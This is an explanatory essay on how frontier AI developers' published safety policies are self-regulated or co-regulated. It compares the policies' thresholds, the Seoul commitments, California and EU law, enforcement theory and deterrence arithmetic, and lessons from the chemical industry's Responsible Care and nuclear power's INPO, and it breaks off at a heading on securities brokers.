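# Self-regulation and co-regulation of frontier AI developers' published safety policies

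## What are published safety policies, self-regulation and co-regulation?

A published safety policy is a public document in which a frontier developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its AI models, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. Examples of these policies include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. California law calls such a document a "frontier AI framework", and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls it a "Safety and Security Framework".

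Developers wrote the first safety policies without any legal duty to. This is self-regulation, in which companies, or an association of them, write, monitor and enforce their own rules. Under co-regulation, companies still help write the rules or carry them out, but a law sets the aims, and a public authority supervises and can enforce. The EU and some US states have begun to attach legal duties to policies that started as voluntary. The dispute is over whether rules that developers write for themselves can be both adequate (strict enough for the danger) and binding (a developer cannot drop them when they become burdensome).

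### What a policy contains

The fullest comparison of the policies' structure is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR compared twelve policies and found nine recurring elements. Six of the policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, had all nine.

Policies name the risk domains the developer watches. The three most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make progress too fast for developers to test for new dangers. Within each domain, the developer works out threat models, which describe plausible paths from a model's abilities to a catastrophe, and uses them to set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards named in the policy once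 a model reaches it. Nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds.

It is hard to write a threshold so that a test can determine whether it has been crossed. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. The company revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

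Developers test whether a model has reached a threshold with, for example, expert-written questions or trials in which novices attempt a task with the model's help. A careless test can make a dangerous model look safe, so seven of the twelve policies promise to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Nine set out when the tests take place. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, saying they may miss new risks. It now bases its safety arguments on all the available evidence and promises to publish them in a Risk Report every three to six months.

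Safeguards fall into two groups. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Deployment measures limit what users can do with the model. They include filters that block dangerous requests, access rules for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters.

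Most policies also contain conditions for halting. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Anthropic's current conditions depend on its competitors. It will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one has contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. In other cases, it says it "would strongly consider" a pause but does not commit to one.

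All twelve policies have provisions on internal accountability and amendment. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether the results were safe. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the board. Anthropic must publish the new text and a record of the changes by the day the text takes effect, but it does not need consent from anyone outside the company. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026, five of them from 2026.

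### If-then commitments

The core of many policies is a conditional promise that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. For example, in version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI writes, as quoted by METR, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the risks they pose "are sufficiently minimized".

For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice with only basic training in the field meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have robust safeguards ready before release and suitable security controls during development. The next level, "Critical", includes a model that could produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while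 developing a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release it.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards after such a finding, so the condition had a consequence, at least by OpenAI's account. But OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold and when a risk is "sufficiently" small, which the clause does not quantify.

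It can also rewrite the clause. Two weeks before the designation, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for urgent work on the company's safeguards: the early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the same day, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework itself.

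### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September. That month the British Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

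The UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of voluntary practices, alongside their answers. One practice was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each, and prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The paper suggested thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. This is a demanding standard, and if it also applied to safeguards, OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" would not meet it. OpenAI published the first version of its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), that December.

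Policies of this kind became a common promise on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates beside the large American developers. Four more companies joined later, and the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list on 7 February 2025.

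The commitments fill about a page, and an online archive of AI policy documents holds an unofficial copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs set out what the signatories will do:

- They assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (paragraph I).
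- They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and check how close a model has come (II).
- They explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, and what they will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme" they will not develop or deploy a model at all (III and IV).
- They keep improving their ability to do all this, and they assign roles and resources to it (V and VI).
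- They report publicly on implementation, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and they explain what part outsiders play, "if at all", in assessing the risks and the framework (VII and VIII).

The text describes these commitments as voluntary. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. The text sets no penalty for breaking a commitment and appoints nobody to monitor companies, so the record of their compliance has depended on outside observers.

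### How many developers have a policy, and how the policies differ

In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also counted twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six Seoul signatories without a policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

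The twelve documents differ a good deal in scope. Google DeepMind's covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). The version of Meta's that METR read covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere's hardly deals with catastrophe and concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Anthropic's current table of thresholds has two rows for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, where OpenAI has just applied its highest tier.

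Developers also measure risk differently. xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmark scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative levels for their flexibility. Developers that track the same danger also set different thresholds for it, so a model could cross one developer's threshold but not another's. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether a novice could use the model to create a known threat. Anthropic's nearest equivalent depends on whether people with basic technical training could use the model to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm the model adds in set scenarios.

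*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the result as a fragmented landscape, in which companies set thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. The paper offers a method for comparing thresholds, but for biological risk it only identifies the evidence still needed to defend a common minimum. The policies therefore disagree partly, but not only, because the science is incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a campaigning non-profit, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks than before, but finds that these sometimes lack independent audits and clear authority over decisions. A company could provide both without waiting for better science.

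### Who writes, monitors and enforces the rules

A regulatory scheme must specify who writes the rules, who checks whether companies follow them, and who acts when they do not. The five forms in the table assign these roles differently.

| Form | Who writes the rules | Who monitors | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Companies or their association | Companies or their association | Companies or their association; no legal duty |
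| Co-regulation | Law sets the aims; companies help write or carry out the detail | Companies, under a public authority's supervision | A public authority can step in |
| Enforced self-regulation (a form of co-regulation) | Each company, subject to a public authority's approval | The company, with checks by the authority | A public authority; breaking the approved rules is an offence |
| Management-based regulation | Law requires a risk plan; the company chooses the measures | The company, with checks by a public authority | A public authority, for failing to plan or to manage the risks |
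| Direct regulation | Legislature or public authority | A public authority | A public authority and the courts |

Anthropic's policy belongs in the top row because the company writes, follows and amends it, and calls it a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, comes closest to management-based regulation. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but they define the thresholds themselves. The EU's Code of Practice is co-regulation because it is a voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law.

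One company can operate under several forms of regulation at once, and some developers now keep separate documents for them. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Publishing a compliance document does not give legal force to promises that appear only in the voluntary one.

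Scholars define self-regulation and co-regulation differently. In 1988, Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, distinguished between voluntary self-regulation, self-regulation that the state mandates, and a mix in which industry handles either rule-making or enforcement and government handles the other. Only the voluntary kind is self-regulation under the definitions in the table. Americans commonly call the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers, a self-regulatory organisation. By the table's definitions it is co-regulation, because membership is mandatory and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Other scholars go further and count an industry as co-regulated if government only monitors it and is ready to legislate. The Seoul commitments, which two governments arranged and announced, might qualify by that measure. However,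 no legal duty backs them and no authority can enforce them, and those two facts matter more than the label in determining whether a policy binds the developer that wrote it.

### Public oversight, transparency duties and procedural safeguards

Lawmakers who want to give company rules more force have three main tools. Public oversight allows a public authority to inspect a company, demand information and impose consequences, as a food inspector can enter a restaurant kitchen and close it. A transparency duty is an obligation to publish or report specified information, such as the ingredients in a packet of biscuits. A procedural safeguard is a required step in how someone makes or challenges a decision, such as the written notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. Others include a duty to give reasons, a route for complaints and protection for whistleblowers.

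A developer can copy two of these tools, transparency duties and procedural safeguards, without any law. Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble what a transparency duty would produce. Its change log, anonymous reporting channel and promise not to retaliate against staff who use that channel are procedural safeguards without legal force. But a company cannot copy public oversight, because writing a policy does not give a public authority power over it. Anthropic concedes something close to this when it writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant developers, decided which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judged whether the arguments were good enough.

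## Why would a company keep rules it wrote for itself?

A company will keep many of its own safety rules without outside pressure, because doing so saves it money or costs it nothing. A drug maker, for example, tests each batch because it would lose customers if it sold contaminated medicine. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, argued that voluntary programmes even stop some violations that would be profitable in the short term, because managers want their staff to take the rules seriously. But he expected companies to ignore most recommendations that would cost them more than those short-term gains. An AI developer has the same incentive to ignore its safety policy when following it would delay the sale of a finished model.

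### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite, a criminologist, drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives and concluded that companies may be better able than governments to police their own conduct, but are not necessarily more willing. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and usually stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Companies could also set traps that the law barred government inspectors from using, such as slipping understrength samples into a laboratory's work to see whether the staff reported them.

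His proposal uses the law to supply the missing willingness:

1. The government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances.
2. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Citizens' groups can comment first, and the agency may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards in legislation.
3. The company sets up an independent compliance group, which does most of the inspecting and recommends discipline for staff who break the rules.
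4. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency. A director who fails to do so commits a crime.
5. Government inspectors audit the compliance group, make occasional spot checks and prosecute. Breaking an approved rule is an offence.

Under a voluntary scheme, a manager can quietly ignore the compliance group. A compliance director's duty to report being overruled discourages this, because a report would probably lead to an investigation and bad publicity, which for most offences would be worse than giving way. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a job somewhat like the compliance director's, but a company's policy cannot by itself make it a crime to conceal that managers overruled the officer.

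Besides the companies' better knowledge, the case for delegation is that rules can fit each company and change quickly. A government rule has to suit every company it covers, so it tends to become either very long or vague, like the laws that require "true and fair" accounts. A company's own rules can be short and specific, which also makes a breach easier to prove. When researchers discover a new danger, an agency can tell every company to rewrite its rules immediately. The willing companies can then follow their new rules while the agency argues with the others. Under a general rule, they would all wait for the final text.

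Safety policies change fast, and Anthropic's has had nine versions. Under Braithwaite's scheme, an agency would have to approve each new version, which would slow a company down but stop it from weakening its rules on its own. He reported that American mine-safety officials needed only a couple of working days to review most plans, but up to thirty for innovative ones. With only about a dozen developers to supervise, an AI regulator would have few rulebooks to read, though most would probably be innovative and therefore slow to review.

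### The enforcement pyramid

An agency that can punish a company still has to decide when to do so. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) observe that business executives sometimes care mainly about profit and sometimes about obeying the law or protecting people. If an agency only persuades, companies will exploit it whenever they are thinking about profit. If it mostly punishes, it insults managers who meant well, spends its money on litigation and provokes organised resistance.

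They therefore recommend a strategy called tit for tat, in which the agency cooperates first, punishes a company that takes advantage, and cooperates again once the company complies. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), Braithwaite says the theory is influential because it reconciles evidence that punishment and persuasion each sometimes work and sometimes backfire.

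The enforcement pyramid sets out the steps by which an agency escalates. The example in the book, which might suit workplace safety or pollution, has six:

1. The agency tries to persuade the company to comply.
2. It sends a warning letter.
3. It imposes a civil fine.
4. It brings a criminal prosecution.
5. It shuts the plant or suspends the company's licence.
6. It revokes the licence permanently.

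The figure is a pyramid because Ayres and Braithwaite expect most cases to end at the bottom and very few at the top. The middle steps matter because a single drastic sanction is hard to use. An agency that can only take a television station off the air will not do so over a minor breach, since the public would find it excessive, and the station knows this. An agency with a penalty for each degree of misconduct can make credible threats.

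A company that negotiates instead of complying puts off its compliance costs and may win concessions. Escalation also removes this incentive to stall, because penalties and inspections increase the longer the company delays.

Ayres and Braithwaite also claim that the more severe the final sanction, the more cases an agency can settle by persuasion. Their evidence for this is thin. In a survey of ninety-six Australian agencies, one group had enormous powers and hardly ever used them, but the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others.

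A comparable enforcement pyramid for frontier developers might run from a regulator's questions up to an order withdrawing a model from the market. Under a purely voluntary policy, the only pressures are persuasion and whatever bad publicity critics can generate.

### When the law should regulate planning

Legislators can also require companies to manage their risks without having an agency approve each company's rules. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare this approach with the two more familiar kinds of rule. In food safety, a technology-based rule might require a particular kind of refrigeration, and a performance-based rule might limit the bacteria in finished meat. A management-based rule requires the company to work out where contamination could enter its process, set limits at those points and monitor them.

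The choice of regulation depends mainly on whether a government can measure results cheaply and whether companies operate in similar ways with stable methods. Performance-based rules work in the first case, and technology-based rules work in the second. Management-based regulation has the advantage when neither condition holds.

Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions for planning rules. The most important harms are rare and severe, so a regulator cannot wait for them to happen and then measure them, and a technical rule written for one generation of models may not suit the next. But the regulator must still be able to judge whether a plan is any good. Coglianese and Lazer's argument shows only that planning rules may suit an industry better than the alternatives, not that they will work. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental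 Performance*, thought such strategies were unlikely to produce large or reliable enough results to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

Coglianese and Lazer also ask what exactly the law should require. In their model, a company first decides whether to study a risk, at a cost C, without knowing what it will find. It then learns M, the profit or loss from acting on the findings. Without any legal duty, it will do the study if the profit it expects is greater than C, and it will act on the findings if M turns out to be positive. This gives four cases:

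| Does the study pay for the company? | Does acting on it pay? | What the law must require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | The study |
| Yes | No | Action, with enough openness about the study to check it |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. They also show that requiring a company to act on what it finds, without requiring it to look, can backfire. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves the company $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will pay for it if it costs less than that. But suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a $2 million measure that helps only the public and that the regulator will force the company to adopt. The study now loses the company $100,000 on average, before counting its own cost, so the company will prefer not to do it.

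The if-then commitments in safety policies give a developer a reason to test less thoroughly, because it must add expensive safeguards once its tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold. A law that enforced the safeguards but left testing to the developer could strengthen that incentive.

### Objections to delegation, and the replies

One objection is that compliance staff have a conflict of interest, because their pay and promotion depend on the company they are checking. This was the greatest concern among readers of Braithwaite's drafts. He answered that in the drug industry these employees generally advanced by finding problems, and that companies could protect them by having them report to the chief executive or a board committee instead of to production or sales managers. In some American firms, only the president could overrule a decision to reject a batch, and had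 to do so in writing. Few presidents would do this to save one batch, because they would be blamed if it injured someone.

That reply is weaker for a frontier developer. One batch of medicine matters little to a company president, but the launch of a flagship model may be the most important event of the chief executive's year. Braithwaite concedes that no arrangement can remove every threat to the compliance group's independence, so he wants to make it a crime to conceal violations that managers have refused to correct.

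Regulators can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they supervise. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that close cooperation makes capture more likely. They propose tripartism, which gives citizens' groups a place in the negotiations between agency and company. In an earlier article, Braithwaite argues that some limits, such as the maximum amount of dust in a coal mine, should be set nationally and not be negotiable.

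Coglianese and Lazer note that if the law requires only "appropriate" measures, a captured inspector can interpret the word in the company's favour. More specific wording prevents this, but it also removes the flexibility that was the reason for delegating. Their compromise is to keep the binding rules general and publish more detailed, non-binding guidance. Companies may still come to treat the guidance as binding.

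Companies may also write loopholes into their own rules. Braithwaite admits that there "can be no satisfactory answer" to this problem. Company lawyers will spend more time on the text than any official. He suspects that a short rulebook for one company would be no easier to evade than a complicated law for everybody, because complexity usually protects corporate offenders. But he leaves the question to evidence. Short rules can also be vague. A prosecutor would struggle, for example, to prove a breach of OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" clause.

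Paper compliance is harder to detect, because a company can produce a good plan and tidy records without changing what it does. A company's knowledge makes it the best author of its rules, but it can also use that knowledge to leave out hazards that an inspector would never notice. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that regulators get involved while companies are still planning, require detailed records and protect whistleblowers. They also discuss outside auditors, who could add to a regulator's limited staff. But an auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator has to check the auditor too.

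### When breaking a rule pays

Most of these replies rely on some penalty. A company that cares only about money will break a rule when

G > p(F + R)

where G is the gain from the breach, p the chance that an authority detects and punishes it, F the fine, and R the other losses that follow, such as lost customers. Braithwaite uses a similar comparison, taken from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, to show that a stricter rule can lead to worse results overall. It costs more to obey, so G rises, while the expected penalty stays about the same. Some companies that kept the milder rule will then break the stricter one.

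Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion would gain $100 million by launching a model before the safeguards in its policy are ready, and let R be zero. A single fine of $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation, would not deter this developer at any value of p, because even certain punishment would leave it $99 million better off. A fine of 3% of turnover, the most that the EU's AI Act allows for a provider of this size, would be $600 million, enough to deter the breach if p exceeds 100/600, or about 17%.

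A fine based on turnover deters a developer only if the authority is willing to impose a large one. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, a 0.3% fine would be $60 million, which it could pay out of what it gained by breaking its rules.

The result changes when the developer faces several fines or loses business as well:

| What the developer loses if caught | Total | Breach stops paying when p exceeds |
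|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | No value of p is high enough |
| 200 fines of $1 million for separate violations | $200 million | 50% |
| One fine of $1 million and $400 million of lost business | $401 million | 25% |
| A fine of 3% of turnover | $600 million | 17% |
| A fine of 3% of turnover and $400 million of lost business | $1 billion | 10% |

Small fines can therefore add up to a deterrent, but only if the law treats a long breach as many violations, for example by counting each day separately. A long breach is also easier to catch. If an authority has a 5% chance of discovering the breach each month, it has about a 19% chance of discovering it within four months, which is enough for the 3% fine to deter.

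An injunction, a court order to stop, works differently because it reduces the gain. If a court halts the launch after the developer has made $20 million of the $100 million and fines it $1 million, the developer still gains $19 million from the breach. The order becomes a deterrent when it costs the developer more than the breach could earn, for instance by keeping the model off the market for longer than the safeguards would have taken.

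Executives can care more about reputation than its effect on profits would suggest. Ayres and Braithwaite describe interviews at large corporations that had been through scandals. Serious financial damage from the publicity was not widespread, but the executives cared deeply about their own reputation and their company's.

A large R still deters only if somebody who can stop the breach is thinking about it. Braithwaite gives the example of Allied Chemical, which illegally released the chemical Kepone into the James River. Kepone earned its maker $600,000 a year in profit, and the pollution eventually cost Allied almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and voluntary payments. With a 3% chance of being caught, the expected cost of the breach would have exceeded one year's profit. Yet the chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. A compliance director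 with a duty to report could have alerted top management to the danger in time to act.

Liability to victims depends on harm, so a court can award damages even if no regulator noticed a breach. A 1% chance of having to pay $5 billion adds $50 million to the expected cost of launching early, which offsets half the gain in this example. But victims have to show that the model caused the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Liability is therefore the weakest deterrent, relative to the damage, for the catastrophes that safety policies are mainly meant to prevent.

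### Why restraint is costly for one company alone

Competition is one source of the gain G. If a developer delays a launch until its safeguards are ready and a rival doesn't, it loses customers to the rival. The table shows one developer's profit or loss in an invented case with two identical developers. An accident at either one would damage public trust in both, and the figures include each developer's share of that risk.

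| | The rival waits | The rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer waits** | $0 | −$120 million |
| **The developer launches early** | +$100 million | −$20 million |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is $100 million better off if it launches early. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both launch early and each loses $20 million, although each would have done better if both had waited. A voluntary policy that binds only one developer leaves it with its worst outcome, waiting while its rival launches. Anthropic responds to this problem by making its conditions for delaying a model depend on what its competitors have done.

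The careless developer is a free rider, because it benefits from the public trust that careful developers earn without sharing the cost. An enforceable rule for both developers changes the choice if the expected penalty for breaking it is more than $100 million. Each can then wait without losing customers to the other, so a developer that wants to be careful may have reason to welcome a law that binds its rivals.

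For industries that still regulate themselves, Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid that covers the whole industry. Its levels, from the bottom up, are self-regulation, enforced self-regulation, detailed government rules where officials may choose whether to punish violations, and rules where punishment is automatic. The government says that it prefers self-regulation but will move up the pyramid if the industry abuses that freedom. Companies then have a stake in one another's behaviour, and an industry association may discipline members whose conduct puts everyone's freedom at risk.

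The threat of regulation has its own free-rider problem, since each company would like to leave the work of preventing regulation to the others. Suppose direct regulation would cost each developer $1 billion, and one developer could gain $100 million by breaking its own rules. If the breach makes regulation five percentage points more likely, it adds an expected cost of $50 million, which is too little to outweigh the gain. A ten-point increase would cancel the gain. One firm's breach would hardly change the odds in an industry of several hundred firms, but it could change them a good deal in one with about a dozen prominent developers.

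All this assumes that developers believe the threat. Ayres and Braithwaite think governments have room to bluff, because companies find it hard to estimate how likely new regulation is or what it would cost. But large developers can lobby against a new law, and the more confident they are of defeating it, the less the threat restrains them.

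## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

Four American industries have tried self-regulation with very different amounts of outside control. Chemical companies wrote their own rules and reported their own progress. Nuclear operators inspected one another while a federal regulator oversaw them. Securities brokers must join a private body that is overseen by a public one. The aviation regulator let Boeing's employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft.

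### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

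The codes specified what companies should manage but not what results they should achieve. For example, the pollution code called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no figure, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year and submitted a report signed by its chief executive, but no outsider had to verify it. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so by 2000, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors may punish one another.

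King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each plant with others in its sector:

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

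The prediction is based on the plant's size, measured by number of employees, and on how emissions varied with size in the same sector and year. A positive result means the plant is dirtier than its peers.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. But members may have differed from non-members in unmeasured ways, and when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up improvement.

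The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than they had before, while members improved at about the same rate as before. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002).

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. This estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution made companies more likely to join but did not affect accidents in any other way. If that pressure also made managers more careful about safety, the estimate is too high.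 Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants each year, but this method cannot correct for differences that the data leave out.

But by an estimate covering the same years, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16%. One possible explanation for the contrast with accidents is that an accident is expensive for the company that has it, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. A code without penalties could then help companies do what is already profitable, such as preventing explosions, but fail to get them to take unprofitable steps.

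From 2005 the association required its members, which had been grading themselves, to obtain certification from an independent auditor. Two studies found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities. Neither study rules out a small effect. An auditor can confirm that a company has a management system and follows it, but a company that sets its own targets can pass by choosing easy ones.

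The programme did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost the other companies about 0.3% of their value. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1%, and after Responsible Care began it became negligible. Barnett and King suggest that members talked more openly with local communities and investors, which could reassure them whether or not the plants had become safer. A shared reputation may therefore fail to make companies behave well, because they may find it cheaper to improve the reputation than the behaviour.

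### INPO and nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that sets standards for running plants and inspects them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees regards INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation. He quotes its founding chairman, who explained why rivals would cooperate: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Another accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every plant in the country.

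The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's inspections in its 2011 report to the US president. INPO sent a team of about twenty people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other operators who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on the inspection report.

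INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. About 40% of sites received a 1, and only 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage at the plants themselves, could see the grades and charged less for sites with the best ones. It also required operators to be active members of INPO or show equivalent oversight. An operator that left INPO would have risked losing its cover, and none ever left.

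INPO had the backing of a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, inspects them independently and can close them. INPO kept its reports confidential but told the NRC if it found serious problems at a plant. Starting in December 1984, inspectors reported that safety was poor at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and that some staff were sleeping on the job. The operator, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough to fix the problems, despite further inspections and letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut, an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The episode made INPO's reputation, but the change in leadership took more than three years and a government order.

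The industry's safety record improved a good deal over the following decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO reports that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near their lowest levels ever, but acknowledges that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024. It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every American operator belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare, and because the NRC also tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation, has criticised INPO for sometimes inspecting with too little scepticism and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders have difficulty judging this because the inspection reports are confidential.

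The National Commission wanted the oil industry to create something similar, partly because the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the industry's safety standards, was also its main lobbyist. The government often adopted these standards as regulations. According to one industry representative, they had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet.

### FINRA and securities brokers

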